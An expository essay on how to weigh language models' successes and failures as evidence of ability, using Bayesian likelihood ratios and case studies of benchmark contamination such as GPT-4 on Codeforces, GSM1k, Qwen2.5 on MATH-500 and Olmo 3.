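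Performance recovered when the factor blamed for the failure was addressed, but the experimenters had changed more than one thing. In the run without code, they told GPT-4 to give only the answer. In the run with code, it usually reasoned at length first, and they asked again whenever it declined to answer. The improvement may therefore owe as much to the written reasoning as to the counting. Both would be auxiliary factors, but telling them apart would have required a run with written reasoning and no code.

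Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They say that solving these problems only requires understanding what it means for a letter to come next or before in the new order, without working out that p is the 21st letter. They had also checked whether the models could find neighbouring letters. Where letters had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one 97% of the time. Millière and Rathkopf reply that a solver still has to keep track of how many steps to take. That is plausible for problems that skip letters, but less so for those that move one place.

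Counting doesn't obviously explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results either. In a puzzle where the solver fills a gap in a grid of numbers, GPT-4 was right 81% of the time when the gap was in its usual corner and 48% when it could be anywhere. People scored about 72% and 77% in the same two conditions. GPT-4 had no trouble finding the gap, since it gave the right position in all nine trials of a separate check. Lewis and Mitchell used short prompts that left the models no room to work through the problem, because the original claim about GPT-3 was about prompts like that. Their results are good evidence that the models' analogies were fragile under those conditions, but not good evidence of what the models could have done with room to reason.

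Newer models have since done far better on Webb and colleagues' shuffled-alphabet problems. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on its high reasoning setting, solved 99% of the problems with neighbouring letters and 97% of those that skip a letter. On its low setting, the same model solved 89% of the neighbouring-letter problems, so most of the extra mistakes reflect the setting and not a missing ability. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 solved only 59% of the neighbouring-letter problems and 30% of the letter-skipping ones, on which people had averaged 51.5%. Long and colleagues don't report whether the models could run code, and the problems had been public for some time, so their results can't establish why GPT-4 failed in 2024.

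### Can failures show that an ability is absent?

The writer Gwern Branwen stated the strong form of this view in 2020, when people were first experimenting with GPT-3. He wrote that sampling, which means having a model generate answers, can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a bad answer might only reflect a badly written prompt, and a better prompt might bring out the knowledge. On this view a success should outweigh a failure, which is the reverse of Ullman's position.

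A correct answer does not always show that a model has the knowledge or competence being tested. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries, and a person who then picks out the right answer has supplied the knowledge. Luck is not a serious explanation for a long correct proof or a complicated program that works, but the model might have memorized the text. In that case it has the knowledge, in the sense of stored information, but has not shown that it could work out the answer. Success is therefore more reliable evidence of knowledge than of competence.

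Failures cannot prove that a model lacks an ability if "prove" means ruling out every possibility, because someone may always find a better prompt. But they can still be strong evidence. If a model could do a task in one out of five fair attempts, the chance of its failing 20 independent attempts would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Twenty failures would be good grounds for rejecting that success rate, but not a rate of one in a thousand, which would be too low for a user to rely on. The attempts have to vary, since 20 failures on the same confusing prompt may be due only to the prompt.

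### Unfamiliar methods and unequal standards

Even when a model succeeds at a task, critics can object that it used the wrong method. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a solution can't be general if it differs from the human one, however well it works. In their view, a model that added numbers by a procedure no person uses would still be competent at addition if the procedure worked on new sums.

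Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against the opposite mistake of treating success as proof of ability. They criticize claims about Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million decisions by people in psychology experiments. Centaur predicts human choices well, and its developers presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that matching people's behaviour never establishes that a system has people's competence, because many different internal processes can produce the same outputs. In their experiment on a standard decision task, other language models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Those models had information about the task but not Centaur's special training.

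Da Pelo and colleagues use "competence" to mean the way people do something, while Millière and Rathkopf use it to mean the capacity to do it, so their positions are closer than they seem. Output alone can't establish that a machine works as a person does, but it can be good evidence of a general method, as with the random ten-digit multiplications. Likewise, a mistake that no person would make is evidence that the model works differently from people, but showing that it lacks the ability requires a separate argument.

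Comparisons between models and people can also overestimate the people. In 2013 Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ability. Millière describes how this could affect grammar tests. Critics might expect a model to be nearly perfect before they credit it with competence, while dismissing people's errors as slips. Measuring how people actually perform helps correct this. The people in Lewis and Mitchell's study solved only 36% of the analogy problems that added a single complication, such as reversing the order of the letters.

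People also make some mistakes that resemble those of language models. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with an old riddle in which a surgeon turns out to be an injured boy's mother. Language models still gave that answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. Nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't reason. Grzankowski and colleagues call such parallels suggestive, but concede that people may be less likely to make the surgeon mistake.

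*The Mimicry Trap*, by Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, describes a broader pattern of reasoning in three parts. An observer has decided beforehand that a certain kind of being can't have some ability. The being then does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else. The observer reclassifies what it did as imitation, and so never has to reconsider. Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in Boston. In 1772 eighteen prominent men questioned her about whether she had written her own poems, and confirmed that she had. Thomas Jefferson later denied that she was a poet at all, and Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind. Gilestro stresses that the comparison with AI concerns only the form of the reasoning.

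Gilestro regards checking a particular test for leaked questions as a routine part of evaluation, but he objects to critics who dismiss every result because the training data might have contained something similar, without saying what would resolve their doubt. He asks them to name in advance a measurable result that would change their verdict and would also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.

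A critic who falls into the trap may still be right about a particular failure, so pointing out the trap can't replace an experiment. Gilestro's question is also fair to ask of the other side. Someone who credits a model with an ability and attributes its failures to auxiliary factors should be able to say in advance which failures would be evidence against that ability once those factors are removed.

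## Weighing each result by how likely it was

On a third view, how much a success or failure counts depends on how probable it was if the model has the ability in question, and how probable it was if the model lacks it. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests that other teachers set. The bad marks count heavily, because they would be very surprising from a student who understood arithmetic but unsurprising from one who had memorized the tutor's questions. The good marks count for little, because either student would probably have earned them.

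Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns this reasoning into arithmetic. Jack Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes how analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried it on warnings of war. They used the form R = PL, where P is the odds on a hypothesis before a new piece of evidence, R is the odds afterwards, and L is the likelihood ratio. If an analyst thinks foreign troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it isn't, then L is 2, and seeing them move there doubles the odds on war.

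To apply the rule to a language model, take two hypotheses about how it handles some kind of problem. Under G, it has a general method. Under M, it relies on memorized answers or shallow patterns. Then:

odds of G to M after a result = odds before it × (probability of the result under G ÷ probability of the result under M)

The quotient in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The result favours G if the ratio is above 1 and M if it is below 1, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), gives the example of a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because so many illnesses cause it.

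### Twenty passes and one failure

The probabilities in this and the following examples are illustrative. Suppose a model has a 0.95 chance of passing a question from a public test under G, which allows for occasional mistakes, and a 0.90 chance under M, because the questions have been online for years. A figure as high as 0.90 is plausible for some tests. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers hid parts of questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Leading commercial models filled in missing answer options far more often than expected by chance, which suggests that the questions were in their training data.

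One pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which is almost no evidence. Twenty independent passes favour G by (0.95 ÷ 0.90)²⁰, or about 3 to 1. Suppose the model also fails an altered problem, and the chance of that failure is 0.05 under G and 0.80 under M. The failure favours M by 16 to 1. All 21 results together favour M by a little over 5 to 1, so someone who started with even odds should give G a probability of about 16%. Cancelling that one failure would take 52 independent passes on public questions.

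Ullman reached the same verdict about the machine that fails 213 × 261, but the verdict here doesn't depend on a rule that failures outweigh successes. If the model had passed the altered problem, the result would have favoured G by 0.95 to 0.20, or 4.75 to 1, more than all twenty public questions combined.

With other numbers, the success outweighs the failure. Suppose the model solves a fresh problem, which it had a 0.80 chance of solving under G and a 0.05 chance under M. This success favours G by 16 to 1. The model then fails a question with unclear wording, which it had a 0.50 chance of failing under G and a 0.80 chance under M. This failure favours M by only 1.6 to 1, so the two results together favour G by 10 to 1. It would take six such failures to cancel the one success.

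| Result | Probability under G | Probability under M | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a public question | 0.95 | 0.90 | G, 1.06 to 1 |
| Failing a public question | 0.05 | 0.10 | M, 2 to 1 |
| Passing an altered problem | 0.95 | 0.20 | G, 4.75 to 1 |
| Failing an altered problem | 0.05 | 0.80 | M, 16 to 1 |
| Solving a fresh, hard problem | 0.80 | 0.05 | G, 16 to 1 |
| Failing a fresh, hard problem | 0.20 | 0.95 | M, 4.75 to 1 |
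| Passing a doubtful question | 0.50 | 0.20 | G, 2.5 to 1 |
| Failing a doubtful question | 0.50 | 0.80 | M, 1.6 to 1 |

In the top half of the table, failures are the stronger evidence because a model with a general method would almost always pass. In the bottom half, successes are stronger because a model without one would usually fail. People are therefore often right to take a failure on an easy question seriously, but by the same reasoning they should also take a success on a hard one seriously.

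In his chapter, Heuer advises analysts to try to disprove hypotheses, and to treat evidence that conflicts with a hypothesis as far more significant than evidence that fits it, since almost any reasonable hypothesis has a long list of facts that fit. This advice doesn't support a fixed asymmetry between successes and failures, because either can conflict with a hypothesis. A solved fresh problem fits badly with M, and a failed easy problem fits badly with G.

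### Passes that share a leak

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the results are independent under each hypothesis, so that one pass doesn't change the chance of the next. Zlotnick warns that pieces of evidence may be independent under one hypothesis but not under another. Leaked tests are a clear example of this.

Suppose that under M there is a 90% chance that the whole test was in the training data, and that the model passes every question if it was and fails every question otherwise. Each question still has a 90% chance of a pass, but so does the full set of twenty, because every pass depends on whether the test was in the training data. Under G, a model that works out every answer and slips 5% of the time has a 36% chance of getting all twenty right. The perfect score, which favoured G by 3 to 1 when the passes were independent, now favours M by 2.5 to 1.

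That calculation assumes that a model with a general method would not have seen the leak. If such a model had the same 90% chance of having seen it, twenty passes would be about equally likely under both hypotheses, with a ratio of 1.04, and the perfect score would be nearly worthless as evidence about the model's method. Failures can also share a cause. If ten altered problems repeat one ambiguous phrase, failing all ten is little more evidence than failing one.

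### Why the counting has to run both ways

Some critics treat a failure as evidence that a model lacks an ability and a pass on the same question as no evidence that it has it. Probability theory rules this out. Before the test, an observer's belief in G must satisfy:

P(G) = P(pass) × P(G after a pass) + P(fail) × P(G after a failure)

The chances of passing and failing add up to 1, so the observer's present belief in G is an average of the beliefs they would hold after a pass and after a failure, weighted by those chances. An average lies between the numbers that go into it, so if a failure would lower belief in G, a pass must raise it, as long as both results are possible. For the same reason, if a pass would not change the belief, a failure would not change it either.

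If the prior belief in G is 0.5, and the pass rate is 0.9 under G and 0.3 under M, the overall chance of a pass is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Belief in G becomes 0.45 ÷ 0.6 = 0.75 after a pass and 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125 after a failure. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by the chance of each result, equals the prior, since 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5.

A pass adds 0.25 and a failure takes away 0.375, which is coherent because the failure was less likely. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, give a more lopsided example. An analyst starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that a process succeeds exactly half the time and that its success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. After five successes in a row, the analyst gives the second hypothesis a probability of 0.84. A sixth success has a chance of 0.80 and would raise this by about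 0.06, while a failure has a chance of 0.20 and would lower it by about 0.24. The failure would change the probability four times as much but is a quarter as likely, so the expected change is zero. Metodiev and colleagues also prove that Bayes' rule is essentially the only way of revising beliefs that keeps this balance for every possible piece of evidence.

Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, broke the balance at a 1942 congressional hearing on Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because he thought it meant that an organized attack was still to come. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) that sabotage is always less likely without saboteurs than with them, so its absence must count at least a little against a conspiracy.

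Some of the essay's readers defended Warren by adding a third possibility, that disaffected people would act on their own. In that case, a complete lack of sabotage could favour a disciplined conspiracy over scattered individuals. The defence is coherent, but it requires that Warren would have treated a few small acts of sabotage as reassuring, which one reader thought very unlikely.

A critic who responds to a pass by suspecting a leak has a better argument than Warren. Suppose an observer gives a 20% chance to a general method, 20% to a leak, and 60% to a model with neither, and that the chance of a pass is 90% in each of the first two cases and 10% in the third. After a pass, the probabilities of a general method and a leak both rise to 43%, and the probability of neither drops to 14%. The critic is right that a leak has become more probable, but reporting only that change omits the equal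 rise in the probability of a general method.

### Three kinds of claim

How much a failure counts against a claim also depends on what was claimed. "The model can do this" might mean that it can do it at least once, that it does it at a stated rate, or that it never fails. If a model passes 20 comparable trials in a row and fails the 21st, the first claim is still true, the third is false, and whether the second holds depends on the stated rate.

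If a system passes 20 trials and then fails one, the claim that it can succeed at least once still holds, since that requires only one genuine success. The failure does disprove the claim that the system never fails, if the question was sound. The 20 passes had not supported that claim well anyway, because a system that fails one time in 20 would still pass 20 trials in a row 36% of the time.

The failure weakens a claim about the success rate by an amount that depends on the rate claimed. Someone who starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely would expect a rate of 95.5% after the 20 passes and 91.3% after the failure. The chance that the true rate is above 80% falls only from 99% to 95%, but the chance that it is above 99% falls from 19% to 2%. The failure therefore matters little to a user who checks every answer, but it is serious for one who can't tolerate one error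 in a hundred.

These figures apply only if the 21 trials are of the same kind. If the 20 passes were on public questions and the one failure was on the only altered problem, the model's success rate on altered problems is estimated from a single trial, and pooling all 21 hides this.

People who disagree about a model may be using the same record to defend different claims. For example, the pre-release GPT-6 Astra's record on the 68 Erdős conjectures supports the claim that the model can settle such problems, but not that it usually does.

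### Guessing and picking the best of many tries

Guessing can reasonably explain one correct answer on a multiple-choice test, but not a long run of them. On a test of 20 questions with four options each, random guessing gets at least half the questions right 1.4% of the time, and all of them right about once in a trillion tests.

The more times a model attempts a task, the more likely it is to succeed at least once by luck. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 1% chance per try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A company that made 100 attempts and announced only the one that succeeded could therefore make a model that nearly always fails look capable.

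The likelihoods must account for the number of tries. In the earlier example, solving a fresh problem favoured G by 16 to 1, because a model without a general method had only a 0.05 chance of solving it on one try. Given 100 independent tries, such a model would succeed at least once with a probability of 0.994. If the developer allowed 100 tries and reports only that the model solved the problem, the success barely favours G.

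The formula can overstate the role of luck when problems differ in difficulty. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) gives each problem its own chance of failure and averages over the set. Suppose a model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 100 tries at every problem would solve 63% of them. The model would still solve only 1%, because more tries don't help with problems it has no chance of solving.

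A success that a computer program has checked, such as a formal proof, supports the claim that the model can do the task at least once, however many tries it took.

Reported failures can also be selected from many attempts. If a model answers 99% of ordinary questions correctly, a user who asks 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one blunder to post online.

### Where the probabilities come from

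One objection is that nobody knows the likelihoods, and small changes to them can matter a great deal. If the altered problem was slightly confusing, a model with a general method might have had a 0.20 chance of failing it instead of 0.05. The failure would then favour M by 4 to 1 instead of 16 to 1, and the whole record, including the twenty public passes, would be close to even.

Zlotnick heard the same complaint at the CIA, where critics said analysts were bound to disagree about the exact figures. Supporters of the method replied that analysts disagreed just as much without numbers, only less openly. That reply is fair but limited. With numbers, the long argument about auxiliary factors becomes partly an argument about whether one figure is nearer to 0.05 or 0.20, and a rough range may settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* notes that even vague hypotheses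 can allow reasonable upper and lower limits on a likelihood ratio. If every value within those limits favours M, the exact one doesn't matter much.

Experiments can narrow the range. Niven and Kao in effect measured how often a model passes under M when they trained BERT on the answer options without the arguments and it still scored 71%. Giving altered problems to people who certainly have the ability provides a rough estimate for G, though a model with a general method may find different things difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes "likelihoodism", the view of some statisticians and philosophers that researchers should weigh evidence this way only where the likelihoods are completely objective, a condition few tests of language models would meet.

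Calling a problem "fresh" also involves a guess about how much it differs from the training data. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a new belief story may differ from one in the training data only in the characters' names, and that it is unclear how novel a test must be to rule out contamination as a plausible explanation. If a very similar problem is online, the chance of solving the supposedly fresh one under M might be 0.60 instead of 0.05, and success would favour G by only 1.3 to 1.

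### Explanations outside the list

G and M also don't cover every possibility. A model might have a general method but misread the prompt, or have a general method for short problems and only patterns for long ones. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a simulated agent that must find a reward hidden behind a wall. If the agent fails, it may not understand that hidden things still exist, may have forgotten where the reward went, or may be bad at getting there. One failure isn't enough to tell which. But if the agent does well on other tasks that demand memory and navigation, it probably failed because it doesn't understand that hidden things still exist.

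Burden and colleagues built this reasoning into a statistical model and applied it to 68 agents from a competition, using 69 tasks that varied the size, distance and position of the reward. They estimated each agent's navigation and eyesight separately, along with any preference for left or right and unexplained noise. Agents with similar overall scores could have quite different abilities. The method requires researchers to know what each task demands, which is easier when the task is to reach a reward behind a wall than when it is to answer a question about literature.

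A broad hypothesis can also change its meaning as evidence comes in. Zlotnick imagines a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. By the time the troops move, an analyst who doubted an invasion would already expect severe pressure short of war. Troop movements fit that expectation just as well, so they are weaker evidence of invasion than they seem in hindsight. M can shift in the same way. Once a model has correctly answered several reworded questions, exact recall is no longer a serious explanation, and M comes to mean only reliance on shallow patterns. Correct answers to further similar rewordings are then likely under both hypotheses, and only a different kind of test will separate them.

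Adding explanations without limit does not solve the problem. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a post on a philosophy of statistics blog, discusses an example from the statistician Richard Royall in which someone draws the ace of diamonds from a shuffled deck. If all 52 cards were aces of diamonds, this draw would be certain, while an ordinary deck would give it a chance of 1 in 52. The draw therefore favours the trick deck by 52 to 1. Any other card would have favoured a different trick deck just as strongly. Royall accepts this and answers that even strong evidence may not overcome a low prior belief.

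Suppose an observer gives a 1% chance that a deck is a trick deck made of 52 copies of one card, and spreads that chance evenly over the 52 possible cards. Drawing one card rules out 51 kinds of trick deck and makes the remaining kind 52 times as probable relative to an ordinary deck. The total chance of a trick deck is still exactly 1%. Excuses invented after a test are like trick decks. "The model had memorized exactly the questions it passed" fits any set of results perfectly, and so does "the model has the ability, but something about each question it failed confused it." An observer should give each excuse only a small probability unless somebody proposed it before seeing the results.

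### Starting odds

The likelihood ratio doesn't determine the starting odds, and much of the dispute may be about those odds. Ullman gave no figure for his presumption against theory of mind, but suppose a sceptic starts with odds of 99 to 1 against G and an enthusiast starts with even odds. Twenty independent passes on public questions would raise the sceptic's belief in G from 1% to about 3% and the enthusiast's from 50% to 75%, so even years of discussing public tests might not bring them much closer.

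Results on fresh problems would quickly bring the sceptic and the enthusiast closer together. If each success were 16 times as likely with the ability as without it, three independent successes would raise the sceptic's confidence in the ability to 98% and the enthusiast's to more than 99.9%. Three independent failures on altered problems, each 16 times as likely without the ability as with it, would lower the enthusiast's confidence to below 0.1%. Someone who starts with a strong presumption against an ability can therefore still learn from successes, as long as both sides accept the likelihoods.

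That condition is hard to meet because people's starting beliefs affect how they judge the evidence. Zlotnick recalls that Cuban refugees in 1962 reported seeing objects like medium-range missiles near Havana. An analyst might doubt these reports because he doubted that the Soviet Union would be foolish enough to send missiles there. Someone who thinks language models can't reason has a similar motive to assume that a test leaked, and someone who thinks they can has a motive to assume that a failed question was unfair. Some of this is legitimate, since an unlikely result is a reason to check the test. But a sceptic who starts at odds of 99 to 1 against the model being able to reason counts the same doubt twice if it also leads him to assume a leak without looking for one.

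## When contamination explained the success

Researchers can check whether test material leaked into a model's training data, and they have found such leaks behind several well-known results. A leak makes passing the test weak evidence of an ability, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### How leaks raise scores and how researchers find them

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in its training data. If a test question appears there with its answer, the model gets better at producing that answer when given the question. Reworded copies and forum discussions can have a similar effect, and so can a published solution without the question, such as a programmer's code for a contest problem.

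Developers try to filter out such material. For GPT-4, OpenAI took three random strings of 50 characters from each test question and searched the training data for them. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* pointed out that this search would have missed a copy with different names and numbers. Companies usually keep the training data secret, so outsiders mostly rely on the indirect methods in the first three rows of the table.

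| Method | Sign of a leak | What else could produce the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Compare problems from before and after the end of the training data (the cut-off) | Scores fall at the cut-off | Newer problems are harder |
| Write a new test that matches the old one | Scores are lower on the new test | The new test is harder, or developers tuned the model to the old test's style |
| Show the model the opening words of a question | It completes the question exactly | The rest is easy to guess |
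| Search the training data | Copies turn up | There are copies, but too few to affect the score |

### GPT-4 and the September 2021 cut-off

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, with training data that mostly ended in September 2021. Horace He tested it on easy problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If a problem's date made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling on the ten older problems would be 1 in 184,756.

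The newsletter AI Snake Oil then looked more closely at 2021 and found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September of that year but none published after 12 September. Contest problems are unlikely to become much harder within a week, so contamination of the training data explains the change better. When given the title of a problem, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, although the model had no internet access.

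This leak did not inflate the Codeforces score OpenAI had announced. The company had used recent problems, and GPT-4 did very poorly on them. The writers suspected that GPT-4's results on professional exams were contaminated too, but they couldn't sort those questions by date. They noted that OpenAI seemed to have used a fresh test for the bar exam.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, studied about 8,100 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023. They counted how often each problem's name appeared on the code-sharing website GitHub. Among problems from before GPT-4's training cut-off, each step up on a logarithmic scale of appearances went with 4.5% higher odds that GPT-4's program would pass a test, after adjusting for difficulty. Among later problems, the estimated difference was zero, with a margin of 1.4% either way. If popular problems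 were simply easier for GPT-4, the pattern should have continued after the cut-off.

They also used Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program. GPT-4 got some of the older puzzles right but none of the 73 from after the cut-off. The researchers asked for only the final answer, not a program. That makes recall a very good explanation of the older passes, since few solvers could work out such answers without one. It also makes the 73 failures weak evidence about whether GPT-4 could have written programs to solve the puzzles.

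On Codeforces problems published after GPT-4's training cut-off, the model still did better on easier problems than on harder ones, as human programmers do. Roberts and colleagues infer that contamination influenced its results but did not fully determine them.

GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, showed a similar drop. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that its success rate on programming tasks fell from 52.0% before its training cut-off to 32.8% afterwards in Java, and from 35.8% to 21.6% in Scala. The rate stayed low and stable in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data. If the drop occurred only because the newer tasks were harder, the rate should have fallen in all four languages, although it had less room to fall in OCaml and Haskell. Leaked older tasks also can't explain how GPT-4o solved about a third of the newer Java tasks.

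### A new test to match GSM8K

Comparing dates works only if a test's questions came out over time. OpenAI published all of GSM8K, about 8,500 grade-school word problems, in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, therefore had people write a matching test, GSM1k, without using language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and made up new ones of similar difficulty. Other people then solved each problem, and the researchers threw out any on which the answers disagreed. After further checks, 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems remained.

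The new test seems comparable to GSM8K. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems, compared with 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both tests, so if a later model does much worse on the new test, harder problems are unlikely to be the reason.

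The models with the largest drops scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new test, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, barely dropped, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

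Zhang and colleagues suggest that the leading models may have held up because they had learned to solve such problems well enough that a leak made little difference, or because their developers had filtered the training data more carefully. The researchers lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for its largest model alone.

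Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size. The 6 points were therefore at most about 11% of Phi-2's GSM8K score. Dismissing the whole score because of the leak would have been a much larger error than accepting it.

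Leaked questions may not have caused all of the gap either. Models that gave GSM8K's exact text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but there were exceptions. One version of Mixtral gave the text the lowest probability and another gave it the highest, yet their gaps were similar. The Llemma models' public training data contained a few GSM8K questions, yet these models showed almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on problems similar to GSM8K's, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it, either of which could raise the score without any leaked questions.

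### Qwen2.5 and the unfinished questions

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models did very well on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, a public test of competition mathematics. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of these unfinished questions correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%.

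In one case, Qwen was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Mathematical skill alone can't answer a question whose main condition is missing. On LiveMathBench, a newer test from May 2025, Qwen completed none of the questions exactly and correctly answered only 2% of the unfinished ones.

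This discovery cast doubt on a series of surprising claims about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and rewards, usually for correct answers, make similar responses more likely. Other researchers had reported that Qwen improved on MATH-500 even with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Poor rewards might have helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers, or Qwen might have been so good at mathematics that almost any training helped.

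To test whether contamination explained the success, researchers generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps that could not have been in Qwen's training data. Training with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these problems. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made the model much worse.

Wu and colleagues also explain how random rewards could bring out memorized answers. The training method is designed to keep each word's probability within about 20% of its earlier value. When random updates push the probability outside that range, the method tends to push it back. A word that starts at 0.50 can drift past either limit, 0.40 or 0.60, so the corrections roughly cancel out. A word that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the only corrections are upward. Words that already have a high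 probability therefore become more likely, and in a leaked solution those are often the words of the correct answer.

Part of the reported improvement came from the chat format that the researchers used to test the original Qwen model. The model had never been trained on this format, which lowered its starting score. Removing the format, with no further training, raised the score by about as much as most of the reported improvement. The format was an auxiliary factor that made the model look less capable than it was, so overcoming it looked like learning.

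The evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500 is very strong. The evidence about random rewards is somewhat weaker, because the long arithmetic problems were not only unleaked but also a different kind of task from competition mathematics. New competition problems would have been a closer comparison. Neither finding shows that Qwen was bad at mathematics. After training with correct rewards, it did better on the new arithmetic problems than the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version. Llama did not manage this, and Wu and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that Qwen had stronger mathematical ability.

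### Planting copies on purpose

Researchers studying GPT-4, GSM8K and Qwen had to infer the effect of a leak from a finished model. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch and deliberately added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH's 5,000 test problems, with solutions, to the training text. Models trained on up to ten copies scored about the same as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply to near the maximum.

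The researchers then changed either the wording or the numbers in the problems, keeping the other the same. Scores on both versions fell to 0.04% or less, however many copies the models had seen. These models had learned to recite solutions and could not apply them to even slightly different problems.

Reciting also became less reliable when models chose words more randomly. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models that had seen few copies, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Long solutions were affected more than short ones because a single wrong word could divert the model from its memorized text. A sharp drop in scores at a higher temperature might therefore help researchers spot memorization in other models.

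A single copy of the test in the training data made the solutions easier for the models to predict but hardly affected how many problems they solved. Signs that a model has seen a test therefore don't prove that its score is inflated. This fits the finding that the Llemma models scored almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8k.

The main limitation is the size of the models, which had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Without leaked copies of the MATH problems, they could solve almost none of them, so their scores couldn't reflect a mix of memorization and real ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models could combine memory with reasoning in ways their experiment can't show.

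The threshold of 100 copies may not apply to larger models either. One hundred copies made up about 2% of the training text for the largest model in the study, but would make up about 0.0004% of the 36 trillion tokens used to train some Qwen models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on more fresh text weakened the effect of the copies, but that larger models gained more from a given number of copies.

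### Reworded copies in Olmo 3

Exact copies of test questions are the easiest to filter out. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for reworded copies in the public training data of Olmo 3. They searched 1% of the text from the first stage of training and all the data from the later stages. Software picked out the training items closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged whether each was equivalent to the question.

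Each of 257 beginner programming exercises from the MBPP test had at least one equivalent in the training data, as did 77.5% of 468 Codeforces problems. The Codeforces figure fell to 28.4% when the researchers checked only the closest match to each problem, so a more thorough search might find more equivalents. The figures also depend on the definition of equivalence, which let the model count a training item that covered only part of a problem.

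The researchers also found that the data for the last stage of training contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a test in which the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues. Olmo 3's score rose from 18% to 28.4% during the previous stage, in which the researchers found no copies, and then to 32.9% during the last stage. If the copies caused all of the last increase, they explain 4.5 points of the 14.9-point improvement.

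Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of copies directly by giving Olmo 3 extra training on half the questions from each of three tests, along with worked solutions. They then tested it on both halves and on a different test from a related field. The third test, MuSR, consists of murder mysteries, and the search had found no copies of it in Olmo 3's original training data.

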